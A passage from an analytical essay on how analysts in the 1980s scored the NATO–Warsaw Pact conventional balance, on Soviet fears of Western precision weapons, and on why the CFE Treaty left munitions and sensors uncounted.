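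These figures show how sensitive a balance can be, but they do not predict how a war would go. Paul Davis of RAND, an American research institute, criticises such calculations in *Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a volume of papers by outside experts commissioned by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress. In Lanchester's equations, armies can fight to the last vehicle, but real units lose cohesion and pull back long before that. Models with a continuous front also handle breakthroughs badly. An attacker may lose heavily in the assault and then recoup the losses in the pursuit. Davis notes that attackers in successful campaigns have historically lost about as much as defenders, not twice as much, as simple models often assume. The example also uses a figure, "twice as effective", that no one can measure in peacetime.

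### American scores

Military planners still needed a way to add up tanks, guns and helicopters of different quality. According to The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency developed the best-known American method, weapon effectiveness indices/weighted unit values (WEI/WUV), in the early 1970s.

The method gives each weapon an index by comparing it with a standard weapon of the same kind. An analyst multiplies that index by the number of such weapons in a unit, and by a weight that reflects military judgement about how much that kind of weapon matters. The analyst then adds the results to get the unit's value, and divides it by the value of an American armoured division to express the unit's strength in armoured division equivalents.

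Suppose, with invented figures, that a division has 300 tanks with a weight of 100 and an index of 1.2. It also has 200 infantry fighting vehicles with a weight of 60 and 72 howitzers with a weight of 90, both with an index of 1. Multiplying each quantity by its weight and index gives 36,000 + 12,000 + 6,480, or 54,480. If the standard division is worth 60,000, this one scores 0.91 of a division equivalent. A better fire-control computer that raises the tank index to 1.3 increases the score to 0.96. A radar aircraft that finds targets for all the division's guns adds nothing to the score, because it is not a weapon and does not belong to the division.

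In *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Lussier (1988) used the method to compare the two alliances. She noted that it leaves out support equipment, training, morale, leadership and tactical aircraft. She thought that leaving out support forces and aircraft might understate NATO's strength, because NATO spent more on support and most observers thought its aircraft and pilots were better.

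Her study also gives a rare estimate of how much uncounted equipment might affect the balance. One option was to spend about $48 billion up to 2008 on the newest tanks, fighting vehicles, attack helicopters and rocket launchers for American units. This would have reduced the ratio of Warsaw Pact to NATO strength by only 2 per cent, partly because the Army had already modernised many of those units. Another option, spending about $50 billion on the sensors and long-range weapons for attacking the Soviet second echelon, would have cut the ratio at the front by 11 per cent sixty days after the Pact mobilised, as much as adding five armoured divisions to NATO.

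The larger figure is much less certain. WEI/WUV has no score for a radar or a data link, so Lussier had to estimate how many Pact units the new systems would destroy or delay and subtract them from the Pact's total. Most of the systems were still in development, and she warned that they might work far less well than planned, or not at all. Her assumptions about them were still conservative compared with those in other studies.

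Assumptions about mobilisation mattered far more than either purchase. If NATO mobilised at once, France fought, and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, the ratio never went above 1.3 in the first ninety days. If NATO waited a week, France stayed out, and the Soviet Union's Pact allies fought, the same weapon scores produced a ratio that rose above 3.7 on the second day and never fell below 1.7.

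Davis writes in the GAO volume that enthusiasts for firepower used these scores to "prove" that infantry divisions were a waste of money, because infantry earned few points for its cost. Yet light infantry could be more useful than tanks in mountains and towns. Pentagon analysts had also argued for years that NATO should either give its divisions credit for the units that repaired tanks, passed orders and moved ammunition, or shift those units' funding to combat units. Davis thought it was unclear which option was right.

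### Soviet coefficients

The Soviet army had its own weapon scores, called coefficients of combat potential. The CIA's *Preliminary Exploitation of a Soviet Document* (1977) analyses a secret list of them that Soviet staffs apparently used for scoring war games. The list rated every weapon on a single scale, with a T-55 tank worth 1.

| Weapon | Soviet score |
|---|---|
| T-55 tank | 1.00 |
| M60A1 tank | 1.10 |
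| M60A3 tank | 1.40 |
| M60A2 tank, which could fire guided missiles from its gun | 2.20 |
| BTR armoured personnel carrier | 0.10 |
| BMP infantry fighting vehicle | 0.80 |
| 152 mm towed howitzer | 0.71 |
| 203 mm towed howitzer | 0.62 |

The M60A3, which had better fire control, scored 27 per cent higher on the list than the M60A1, although the two counted the same under the CFE Treaty. On that scale, 1,000 M60A3s were worth about 1,273 M60A1s.

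The CIA's analysts inferred that the Soviet scores gave the most weight to accurate long-range fire, then to armour, and the least to mobility. They thought the BMP's anti-tank missile was probably the main reason it scored eight times as much as a BTR. As a rough measure, these scores suggest that the treaty's sub-limit of 18,000 better-armed vehicles cut the maximum score from these two types by about a third. A bloc with 30,000 BMPs would have scored 24,000 points, but the sub-limit reduced the maximum to 18,000 × 0.80 + 12,000 × 0.10, or 15,600. A bloc with 30,000 BTRs would score only 3,000, so forces with the same treaty count could still differ by a factor of five.

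Some of the scores look doubtful. The T-10M heavy tank scored slightly higher than the much newer T-72, and the CIA saw no obvious reason why. The M60A2 scored twice as high as the M60A1, but the US Army withdrew the M60A2 in the early 1980s after persistent trouble with its complicated missile system. Both cases suggest that the scores reflect a weapon's design better than its performance in service.

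Soviet staffs scored a division by adding up the points for its weapons. The standard was a motorised rifle division worth 651 points, so one worth 842 points had a strength of 1.29. Guided anti-tank missiles were listed separately in the scoring system, so it covered munitions better than the treaty did. But the division scores apparently accounted only for differences in equipment, not for training or how many of a unit's posts were filled.

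An earlier Soviet study, *Determining the Balance of Forces in Ground Forces Large Units* (Perventsev and Sokolov, 1976), tried to include command. This secret 1968 article, which the CIA later translated, calculated the value of whole divisions by simulating a battle between a Soviet division and each likely opponent. Perventsev and Sokolov ran the model first as if information reached every headquarters instantly, and then with the radio equipment the divisions actually had, treating disrupted control as extra losses for both sides. An American mechanised division with Lance missiles was worth 1.17 Soviet divisions in the first version and 1.29 in the second. A West German tank division with the same missiles was worth 1.22 in the first and 1.43 in the second.

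In one example, 18 Soviet divisions faced eight NATO ones, a Soviet lead of 2.25 to 1 by simple count. Weighting the divisions by these values reduced the lead to 1.75 to 1. In another example, each side had 16 motorised or mechanised divisions, and the weighted totals were 16.38 for the Soviet side and 17.12 for NATO. The gap is small, but the Soviet total included extra artillery and missile units attached to five of its divisions.

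The simulated battles included nuclear weapons, and some of the highest coefficients went to divisions with more missile launchers, so the coefficients are of little use for judging a purely conventional war. Perventsev and Sokolov wrote that they would need recalculating whenever the amount of equipment changed or new weapons arrived.

### The 1988 review

In December 1988, three months before the CFE negotiations opened, the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported to Congress on the balance in Europe. It had held two expert workshops, one on American views of the balance and one on Soviet views. GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988) records a general view that the Pact might not have a large manpower advantage if it attacked after short preparation, because too few of its forces were stationed forward. Most scenarios still favoured the Pact, according to a summary of the report.

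The methods used in the papers behind the review were far from agreement. Simple counts gave the Pact 2.4 tanks for every NATO tank in Central Europe. Analysts who used weighted ratios for the whole theatre thought NATO's chances were reasonable if the Pact's advantage was below about 1.5 to 1, and worrying at 2 to 1. Davis preferred war games and simulations that covered many scenarios, and he found no stable answer. Changing only the assumed intensity of the fighting could turn a Pact victory into a successful NATO defence, and plausible estimates of loss rates differed by at least a factor of two. The value of a new weapon also depended on the scenario. A system for attacking Pact forces on the move might be worth a great deal if both sides were still rushing troops forward, but much less if they had had weeks to prepare.

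John Battilega and Judith Grange write in the GAO volume that the Soviets used several indices instead of one. Some were plain ratios of like to like, such as tanks to tanks. Others accounted for accuracy, rate of fire and reliability. Soviet writers wanted to include morale and leadership too, but most had concluded that this was impractical.

John Hines, another contributor, questioned what equality across a whole theatre would mean. Soviet planners had concluded from their military history that an overall ratio between 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 was enough to attack, because they could move forces from quiet sectors to build up an advantage of three or four to one where they meant to break through. At Stalingrad, with roughly equal forces across the front, the Soviet army concentrated its tanks this way and encircled 22 German divisions. Equal ceilings alone would not prevent such an attack.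 The defence would depend largely on sensors and command, which affect how soon the defender sees the concentration and moves reserves to meet it.

Experts disagreed about whose equipment was better. Record (1987), in *Soviet Ground and Tactical Air Forces*, rated the quality of Soviet ground weapons "second to none" and thought the T-80 a match for the American M-1. Ten years earlier, the secret Soviet list had ranked the M-1's prototype above every new tank the Soviet army was known to have fielded. Soviet tanks had improved in between, so both judgements may have been right when made. If so, any weights in a treaty would have gone out of date within a decade.

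### Biddle and his critics

Record also argued that battles usually depend more on how an army uses its weapons than on how many it has. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, developed the most detailed theory of this kind, mainly in his book *Military Power* (2004). He argues that successful armies since about 1917 have used what he calls the modern system. Attackers advance in small groups from cover to cover while other weapons keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders also disperse, hide, and arrange their positions in depth with reserves behind them.

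Biddle accepts that weapons have become far more lethal, but argues that this mainly endangers troops in the open. An army that has mastered the modern system offers few targets, so a better gun or missile is less effective against it, while one that has not suffers more with each new generation of weapons. On this view, technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but has a much smaller effect between two skilled ones.

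In Lanchester's terms, a tank's effectiveness depends partly on its target. Suppose the side with the inferior tanks uses cover to halve the rate at which its opponent hits it, without reducing its own fire. This cancels the other side's twofold advantage in effectiveness, and 20,000 tanks against 20,000 is a draw. The effect can be just as large in the other direction. Davis cites an estimate that German forces in the Second World War were twice as effective as Soviet ones in tactical fighting, man for man and tank for tank.

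Two of Biddle's historical cases turned out differently from what the equipment would suggest. In March 1918 the German army broke through British trenches on the Somme with hardly any tanks and no great technical advantage. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, the British attacked in Normandy with three armoured divisions and command of the air, but a deep German defence stopped them after about ten kilometres. In his third case, the 1991 Gulf War, Biddle argues that American technology was so deadly because Iraqi troops were poorly dug in and badly handled.

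Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, criticized Biddle's theory as a theory of battle and not of war, since a state can win battles and still fail politically. That objection matters little here, because the CFE Treaty was concerned with the opening battles. Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen objected that Biddle's evidence might come from the early stages of a revolution in sensors and guided weapons. If sensors could find dispersed and hidden troops, cover would lose much of its value. Biddle's work on Afghanistan offers a partial answer. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, American forces searched a small mountain battlefield with every sensor available, but found fewer than half of the enemy positions they eventually identified. They discovered the rest only when troops met them on the ground.

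That is good evidence against the strongest claims made for the sensors of 2002, though not against those made for all later sensors. It also concerns men hiding among rocks, whereas NATO's planners had in mind a tank division driving along a road to the front, which cannot hide in the same way. Skill and equipment are also hard to separate, because dispersed units need radios to act together and night sights to keep moving after dark. Biddle's argument is a strong reason to distrust a fixed score for a guided missile or a radar, but a weaker reason to ignore such equipment.

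### A ceiling weighted by quality

A treaty could in principle have limited points weighted by quality instead of numbers of tanks. Leonard Sullivan, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, proposed a simple form of this in the GAO volume. He wanted an international effort to classify weapons as new, mature or obsolete, and their operators as primary or secondary military powers. He thought the six resulting classes would be much better than a plain count. But he reported that NATO had no accepted method of weighting and that many experienced observers doubted whether negotiators could deal with quality at all.

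If the ceilings had used a finer scale, such as the Soviet scores, an army at its limit would have had to give up some tanks to upgrade the rest. Under a ceiling of 20,000 points, an army equipped only with M60A1s could have kept about 18,180 tanks. If it had upgraded them all to M60A3s, which had better fire control, it could have kept only about 14,290, some 3,900 fewer. NATO relied on quality to make up for smaller numbers, so it had little reason to accept such a ceiling. Every state would also have had a motive to understate the quality of its weapons, and inspectors would have had to examine sights, computers and ammunition to verify the scores.

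The parties would then have had to agree on the scale itself. Under Lanchester's laws alone, a tank twice as effective as an ordinary one could be worth anywhere from 1.41 to 2 ordinary tanks, and comparing different kinds of weapon was harder still. Sullivan noted that Soviet proposals for trading tanks against NATO aircraft ranged from 20:1 to 40:1. The CIA had suggested in 1977 that the secret list might show which troop reductions Moscow would regard as balanced, but the list was never meant for negotiators. Soviet leaders did not always listen even to their own analysts. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports that Vitalii Tsygichko, who ran a department that modelled war in Europe for the Soviet General Staff, said military leaders had suppressed his findings about the effects of nuclear war. The two alliances' published tables of forces differed even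 on simple counts.

A detailed points system therefore had almost no chance of being agreed in 1990. A few broad classes were possible, since the parties did agree on a sub-limit for armoured vehicles with larger guns. They might have set a similar sub-limit on the newest tanks, but sorting allies' soldiers into primary and secondary powers would have been much harder to accept. Even Sullivan's six classes would have graded only weapons and the armies that used them, leaving out radar aircraft and command networks that made all the weapons more effective.

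## What did Soviet leaders fear about the quality of NATO's forces?

The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and guns than NATO, but Soviet leaders feared that better Western weapons would cancel that lead. From the mid-1970s, Soviet military writers argued that a military-technical revolution had begun, a change in weapons so large that armies would have to reorganise and fight differently. They meant mainly the force multipliers that the CFE Treaty later left uncounted, such as guided munitions, sensors and automated command systems.

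### A third revolution

Soviet theorists counted three military revolutions in the twentieth century. Engines brought the first, which led to the theory of deep armoured offensives and to the strategic bombing of the Second World War. Nuclear weapons and missiles brought the second in the early 1950s. According to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Adamsky's study of the Soviet military press, the theorists announced the third, with microelectronics, lasers and automation in general in mind, before NATO had settled on its plans for deep strikes. A separate discussion about how to counter NATO's new doctrines gathered pace in the late 1970s and merged with the discussion of the third revolution.

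Long-range guided weapons threatened the Soviet plan of attack because NATO could use them to strike the second echelon on the road, which also meant the Soviets could no longer choose when the battle would begin. Soviet analysts concluded from NATO's exercises that conventional weapons could destroy the second echelon, that a war could stay non-nuclear for much longer than before, and that conventional forces could take on more tasks without nuclear support.

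In 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise. From that year the journal *Foreign Military Review* published an unprecedented number of articles on Western sensors, long-range weapons and the automated systems that linked them. By 1980 the General Staff's classified journal, *Military Thought*, was also covering the subject extensively. This is fairly good evidence that the worry was genuine, since officers writing for one another in secret were not trying to influence the Western public, although they did have a budget to defend. By the end of Leonid Brezhnev's rule in 1982, the General Staff was suggesting that the United States might pull ahead, and it wanted more money and more control over industry.

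The theorists had at first been more hopeful. Adamsky reports that they expected both sides to acquire guided weapons and new sensors at about the same rate, so the advantage would go to whichever army first worked out how to use them. Soviet officers were good at working out such things. But the two sides did not acquire the technology at the same rate, which removed much of the reason for confidence.

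From 1984 the army also held very large exercises in strategic defence, which had received little attention while planners concentrated on the offensive. These exercises began before Mikhail Gorbachev, who made defence the official policy, came to power in 1985.

### Ogarkov's case

Marshal Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, made the best-known public case for concern about the quality of conventional weapons. *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) shows from Ogarkov's articles and books that he believed a country under nuclear attack would always keep enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in return. He also thought it impossible to keep a nuclear war limited. He said a conventional war "could" turn nuclear, but he did not call this inevitable. If neither side could gain from using nuclear weapons, the result of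 a war would depend much more on the quality of the conventional ones.

In May 1984 Ogarkov told *Red Star*, the Soviet armed forces' newspaper, that new conventional weapons were becoming "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". His 1985 book, *History Teaches Vigilance*, described wide-ranging American research meant to bring the effects of conventional weapons close to those of nuclear ones. He also argued that the growing range of these weapons would draw a whole country into the fighting at once, unlike in earlier wars.

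Soviet writers compared guided weapons with tactical nuclear weapons by the tasks they could perform. A nuclear warhead can miss a bridge or a headquarters by a wide margin and still destroy it, while a guided weapon needs only a small charge because it lands on the target. Major-General V. Makarevskiy wrote in 1980 that the new weapons could do many jobs previously assigned only to tactical nuclear weapons. V. Kuznetsov pointed out in 1986 that they left no radioactive ground for the attacker's own troops to cross and avoided the political complications of nuclear use. They also needed no ranging shots, so the first sign of an attack might be a hit.

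A passage that Ogarkov revised between 1982 and 1985 may show how far his thinking had moved. FitzGerald compares the two versions in *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation* (1986). Both describe a campaign by several groups of armies across a whole region. In 1982 Ogarkov wrote that strategic nuclear forces allowed the supreme command to substantially influence the achievement of the war's aims. In 1985 he left those forces out, yet wrote that the command could now influence the course and outcome of the war "directly and decisively". Soviet writers of the 1960s had used similar words about massed nuclear strikes. FitzGerald infers that Ogarkov was now thinking of precise conventional weapons. That is plausible, but it rests partly on the omission of nuclear forces. The 1985 passage attributes the command's influence to the range and mobility of troops, aircraft and ships, and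 does not mention guidance.

Soviet authors often described American doctrine when they wanted to discuss present or future Soviet doctrine, so public statements of this kind need careful reading. They also wrote about weapons that did not exist. In the mid-1980s several of them listed conventionally armed versions of the Pershing II missile and of air- and ground-launched cruise missiles among NATO's means of attack, and one added the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile. FitzGerald noted in 1986 that the United States had no conventional version of the Pershing II or of either type of cruise missile. The articles are good evidence of which technologies Soviet officers took seriously, but not of what NATO could do at the time.

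Other Soviet leaders shared Ogarkov's concern. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* in 1983 that the United States was creating reconnaissance-strike complexes of great precision and range. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's joint forces, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who succeeded Ogarkov, gave similar warnings. FitzGerald found no sign in the published writings of a dispute within the military over new technology, although a popular Western explanation held that Ogarkov lost his post because he demanded it too insistently.

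A dispute between Ogarkov and Ustinov might not have appeared in published writings. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeyev on the General Staff, told Hines and colleagues in a 1993 interview that the two men had quarrelled over whether to break up the separate air defence service and over who should choose the types and numbers of weapons. Ogarkov wanted the armed forces to choose, while Ustinov wanted to leave the decision to the party's Defence Council and the commission that ran the arms industry. By 1982 their relations were so bad that Ustinov dealt with Akhromeyev instead of Ogarkov. So the two men could agree that Western precision weapons were dangerous and still disagree about who should decide what to build in response.

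In 1985 Akhromeyev warned *Red Star*'s readers about precision weapons, but during the 1991 Gulf War he told Hines and colleagues that the Americans might be overestimating theirs. He said that thousands of Iraqi tanks were still intact after 5,000 American sorties, even though Iraq had no electronic countermeasures, and that a more advanced opponent would find ways to make tanks invisible. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought all along that the danger was serious but that Soviet engineers could deal with it.

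### What American intelligence concluded

Secret assessments by American agencies agreed that much of this concern was real. According to the CIA's *The Impact of Soviet Economic Problems on Soviet Arms Control Positions* (1986), Soviet leaders thought the greatest potential threat to victory in a conventional war was technology that might make it impossible to operate large armoured forces. They also wanted to avoid an open-ended high-technology race in which they thought they would always be behind. But the agency believed they doubted that Western governments would spend enough in peacetime to turn the technology into a strong defence.

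The same assessment suggests that fear could make the Soviet Union react to weapons that never entered service. Soviet designers developed the MiG-25 interceptor to shoot down the American B-70 bomber, and kept it after the United States cancelled the B-70. By 1986 they were already working on countermeasures to Assault Breaker and to NATO's plans for attacking the second echelon, which the CIA described as still largely conceptual. Soviet planners thought they had to start early to have any hope of keeping up.

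The CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989) describes two ways the new weapons could spoil a Soviet offensive. They could raise losses so high that even a successful attack might not be worth it, because troops would be "gnawing through" one defensive line after another instead of breaking out quickly. They could also cut off the front from reinforcements from the Soviet Union, and without them the attackers might have too few forces to advance rapidly.

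Delay mattered because the Pact's ammunition would run out. According to the estimate, its stocks in the western theatre could support an offensive for up to 90 days if NATO's forward defences collapsed within three days, but for only about 30 to 45 days in total if a breakthrough took at least two weeks of intense fighting. Holding up the Soviet army for about ten more days could therefore halve the time it could keep fighting, unless the Pact brought in more ammunition from elsewhere.

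Batenin's description of the Soviet plan supports this. He told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff expected its first operation to advance 500 kilometres in five to seven days. By then, the attacking force would have lost half its tanks, and half of the remaining force would have outrun its supplies. On those figures, about a quarter of the tanks would still be fighting with supplies of fuel and ammunition, so any rise in losses could have endangered the plan.

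Even so, Batenin recalled that by 1987 many General Staff officers thought they at last had everything such an operation needed. This is hard to reconcile with a general sense of alarm. Most likely, they felt ready for the forces NATO had at the time, and the fear was about those it might have in the 1990s.

### The defence ministers' meeting of July 1988

The Warsaw Pact's defence ministers discussed the military balance in private in Warsaw on 15 July 1988, while deciding whether to publish their force figures. The minutes survive in a German military archive and are published in translation as *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988).

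Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, told his colleagues that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were roughly balanced. The Pact had about 30,000 more tanks, but NATO's were better. The Pact led in artillery by about 1.2 to 1 and had more launchers for non-nuclear tactical missiles, while the United States had more aircraft. He said NATO's lead in helicopters and anti-tank weapons made up for the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery. He complained that the Americans looked first at quantity and wanted the Pact to reduce its advantages on land without negotiating over attack aircraft, helicopters and navies.

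Yazov also said that the Americans cited the bridging equipment of the Pact's engineers as proof that its divisions were built for attack. The same reasoning later led to a separate limit on armoured bridge-layers in the CFE Treaty. In the published extracts, no one at the meeting proposed a similar limit on NATO's guided munitions or sensors.

Summing up, Florian Siwicki, the Polish minister, called the smaller allies' equipment a quality problem and said that the Pact had to reach parity in the quality of its military technology. He added that NATO could turn research and development into production faster than the Pact. This worry differed from Yazov's because an army can measure and perhaps correct the inferiority of its tanks, but if its industry is slower, it will fall behind again with every new generation of weapons.

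Siwicki had good reason to raise the point. In 1986 the CIA had judged that the army of every Soviet ally except East Germany was falling further behind the Soviet standard. It also reported that Soviet industrial equipment averaged 20 years old in the early 1980s and the United States was years ahead in most advanced manufacturing technologies.

The minutes are the best direct evidence of what the ministers told one another, though they do not record a candid technical review. Yazov was preparing his allies to argue in public that the two sides' forces were balanced, and he warned that publishing the figures badly would hand the West Germans and the Americans a victory. But he also insisted that the numbers be exact, because NATO already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks and would expose a lie in either direction. Siwicki's remark about production is more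 convincing, because he was admitting a weakness that the Pact had no reason to advertise.

### Two tables of the same armies

The ministers planned to agree on publication in October, but NATO published first. Its report of 25 November 1988, *Conventional Forces in Europe: The Facts*, showed the Pact far ahead in everything it counted. The Pact's defence ministers approved their reply on 30 January 1989, and Strezov, Bulgaria's representative to the United Nations, reproduced it in full in a letter to the Secretary-General (1989). The figures below come from that letter and two Los Angeles Times reports, *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* and *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. Each pair gives the Pact's total first.

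| Category | Warsaw Pact's table | NATO's table |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 59,470 to 30,690 | 51,500 to 16,424 |
| Artillery | 71,560 to 57,060 | 43,400 to 14,458 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 11,465 to 18,070 | 44,200 to 18,240 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,876 to 7,130 | 8,250 to 3,977 |
| Helicopters | 2,785 to 5,270 | 3,700 to 2,419 |
| Personnel | 3.57 million to 3.66 million | 3.09 million to 2.21 million |

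The Pact's table matches what Yazov had said in private. It shows the Pact ahead by 28,780 tanks, close to his figure of 30,000, and by about 1.25 to 1 in artillery. So the ministers did not invent the claim of "rough parity" for Western readers after privately admitting something else.

The two tables give nearly the same size for NATO's anti-tank force, 18,070 and 18,240, although the two sides used different rules and the match may be partly luck. But NATO's figure for the Pact's force is nearly four times the Pact's own figure. As a result, the Pact's table shows a NATO lead of 1.6 to 1, while NATO's table shows a Pact lead of 2.4 to 1.

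Part of the explanation is that the Pact's table counted only launchers for anti-tank missiles. According to the table's notes in Strezov's letter, it included vehicle-mounted launchers in regiments and larger formations, and portable launchers in battalions. The missile on a BMP infantry fighting vehicle was probably not counted, because BMPs served in battalions, where the table included only portable launchers. NATO also counted anti-tank guns, and the Soviet army had many of them. According to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, the British defence ministry adopted this rule in 1989, when it moved anti-tank guns out of its artillery totals to match NATO's practice.

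That cannot be the whole explanation, because NATO's rules also left out infantry fighting vehicles and helicopters that carried anti-tank missiles, which should have reduced the Pact's total. Some Soviet tanks could also fire guided missiles through their gun barrels, and an opposition member of Parliament asked for a count without these. The minister, Archie Hamilton, replied that the Pact had 13,700 anti-tank weapons in the central region in late 1988. If that was right, the Pact had more anti-tank weapons in that region than it had declared for all of Europe.

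The Pact's total for NATO helicopters was large because it included naval helicopters such as the Sea King, transports such as the Iroquois, and light scouts such as the Kiowa. The Pact counted the equivalent Soviet types too, but NATO had more of them. Many of these helicopters carried no guided weapons and would not have counted as attack helicopters under the CFE Treaty.

The two sides also counted tanks and artillery differently. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact counted all tanks. The Pact included equipment in storage, but NATO left it out, saying it could not count what the Pact had stored. NATO counted artillery from 100 mm up, while the Pact counted guns from 75 mm and mortars from 50 mm. The lower thresholds suited the Pact's argument because NATO armies had many small mortars and guns. Turkey alone accounted for about a quarter of the artillery that the Pact attributed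 to NATO.

The broader rules also raised the Pact's own totals. It declared about 8,000 more tanks and 65 per cent more artillery than NATO had estimated. A government trying only to look weak would not have chosen such rules. But they raised NATO's totals by an even larger proportion, so the Pact's advantage in tanks fell from 3.1 to 1 in NATO's table to 1.9 to 1 in the Pact's.

The comparison of aircraft depended heavily on how they were categorized. The Pact's total included 1,829 interceptors that could not attack ground targets, compared with 50 in NATO's. The Pact listed bombers, fighter-bombers and ground-attack aircraft separately, which let it show NATO ahead by 4,075 to 2,783. About 1,600 of NATO's combat aircraft were naval, and NATO's own table excluded them. The Los Angeles Times printed totals of 10,659 for the Pact and 11,205 for NATO, which result from adding the attack aircraft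 to figures that already included them. This double counting turned a small Pact lead into a small NATO lead.

The Pact also admitted that it had far more tactical missile launchers than NATO, 1,608 to 136. This lead was connected to its shortage of attack aircraft. In 1986 the CIA had described short-range missiles as the Soviet army's way of making up for its weak air forces, since the missiles could hit defended or urgent targets that aircraft might not reach.

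Neither table measured quality, but the Pact's ministers brought it in indirectly by adding categories of weapon in which NATO was strong. By the Pact's own figures, NATO had 6,605 more anti-tank missile launchers and 2,485 more helicopters, a total of 9,090. To offset the Pact's lead of 28,780 tanks, each of these weapons would have had to be worth about three tanks, before counting the Pact's lead in artillery. An Apache with a full load of missiles might be worth that much, but a transport helicopter hardly would be.

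In his 1987 paper, Record made a simpler objection to NATO's supposed lead in anti-tank weapons, which was that tanks should be counted because they destroy other tanks. Adding together each side's tanks and missile launchers from the Pact's table gives the Pact 70,935 anti-tank weapons and NATO 48,760. He also noted that the Soviet army had mounted a higher proportion of its anti-tank weapons on vehicles, which made them easier to move where they were needed.

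Western officials drew the conclusion that suited NATO. Hamilton told Parliament that NATO's figures confirmed the Pact's major superiority in tanks and artillery, the weapons relevant to an offensive (Hansard, 1988). Air Force Magazine's *We Say/They Say* (1989) printed the rival counts together and observed that everyone agreed the Pact was well ahead in most combat categories. The Pact did lead in tanks and artillery, but that does not answer Yazov's argument that NATO's strengths lay in other categories.

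### Was NATO's equipment really better?

Western assessments of the late 1980s rated NATO's forces less highly than Yazov did. The intelligence estimate of February 1989 found that the Soviet Union had matched or exceeded NATO in nearly every major category of ground weapon, partly because it feared NATO's new technology. Record rated Soviet ground weapons just as highly and thought the gap in quality had also narrowed substantially in the air, though the best American fighters were still clearly superior.

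Each side thus gave the other credit for good tanks. One likely reason is that Yazov was speaking of the whole tank fleet, which included tens of thousands of older machines, whereas Record compared the newest Soviet tank with the newest American one. NATO's tanks could be better on average even if the two sides' best models were equal.

Military services also benefited when their opponents looked strong, and Western estimates had been badly wrong before. An American Air Force secretary once called the MiG-25 the finest interceptor in the world. After a Soviet pilot flew one to Japan in 1976, Western engineers found that its radius of action was a third of their estimate and its speed 40 per cent lower than they had thought. Record said that overestimating Soviet aircraft served only the American Air Force's budget. Soviet generals who wanted money for electronics had a similar reason to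 praise NATO's weapons.

The evidence for a lasting Western lead is stronger in the technologies that the CFE Treaty did not count. Record cites figures from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff that put the United States ahead in 14 of the 20 most important basic technologies. He thought that Soviet aircraft might be further behind in 2000 than in 1987, and did not rule out the same for the ground forces. The Soviet army had caught up with the West while keeping its numbers, but he doubted that it could continue to keep up and stay as large.

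The CIA reached much the same view in its 1989 estimate. It expected the Soviet army to replace old weapons with fewer new ones because advanced models were so much more expensive. It also thought that slowing NATO's progress in advanced weapons was one of Moscow's main aims in arms control, although the treaty Moscow signed the following year did not count most of these weapons.

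## Why were munitions, sensors and networks left out of the ceilings?

Soviet leaders feared NATO's guided weapons and sensors, yet they signed a treaty that put no ceiling on most of them, probably for four reasons. NATO mainly wanted to remove the equipment needed to seize territory. Inspectors would have had trouble counting small munitions or examining software. NATO did not want to bargain away its technical lead. And Moscow may have hoped to slow NATO's progress by other means, or to catch up later. The evidence about NATO's purpose is much better than that about Moscow's calculations.

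### Fifteen years of counting soldiers

The earlier Vienna talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions dealt mainly with troop numbers in Central Europe. In February 1988 they were still deadlocked over how many troops each side already had and how to verify cuts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control in Europe*. France, which had one of the largest armies in Western Europe, had always refused to take part. The talks ended on 2 February 1989 at their 493rd plenary meeting, according to John Borawski. Cremasco's *Past, Present and Future of Arms Control in Europe* calls them the longest inconclusive arms negotiation between East and West.

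The CFE negotiators also failed to agree on limits for troop numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, which reproduces an official American history, reports that American negotiators expected counting equipment to be difficult but thought counting people might be impossible, especially while armies were reorganising, shrinking or expanding quickly. The parties would also have had to decide whether to include reservists, naval infantry and troops in transit. Instead, they promised not to increase their peacetime troop strength and to keep negotiating. Only Germany accepted a numerical limit, of 370,000 troops.

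NATO had also decided against equal cuts. In *Conventional Arms Control*, a statement from their March 1988 summit, the allies argued that equal reductions, in numbers or percentages, would not remove the disparities that threatened stability. If one side has twice as many tanks as the other, a 20 per cent cut on both sides leaves it with twice as many. The allies said they would concentrate on what each side could keep. Although they did not mention it, a ceiling also makes disputes over the starting figures matter less, because the two sides need to agree only on how much equipment remains.

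### The mandate of January 1989

The sixteen members of NATO and the seven of the Warsaw Pact spent almost two years agreeing on what to negotiate. They completed their mandate on 10 January 1989, and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) attached it to the concluding document of its Vienna meeting. East Germany had united with West Germany by the time the other twenty-two states signed the treaty.

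The mandate covered conventional armed forces, including their "armaments and equipment", based on land between the Atlantic and the Urals. It excluded nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and naval forces, but not munitions, sensors or command systems, and the word "equipment" could cover a guided shell or a ground radar. The parties also agreed that a conventional weapon could not be left out just because it had other capabilities, which mattered for aircraft and guns that could also deliver nuclear weapons.

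Any party could have proposed a ceiling on guided munitions, but it would have needed the consent of the other 22, because the negotiators decided by consensus.

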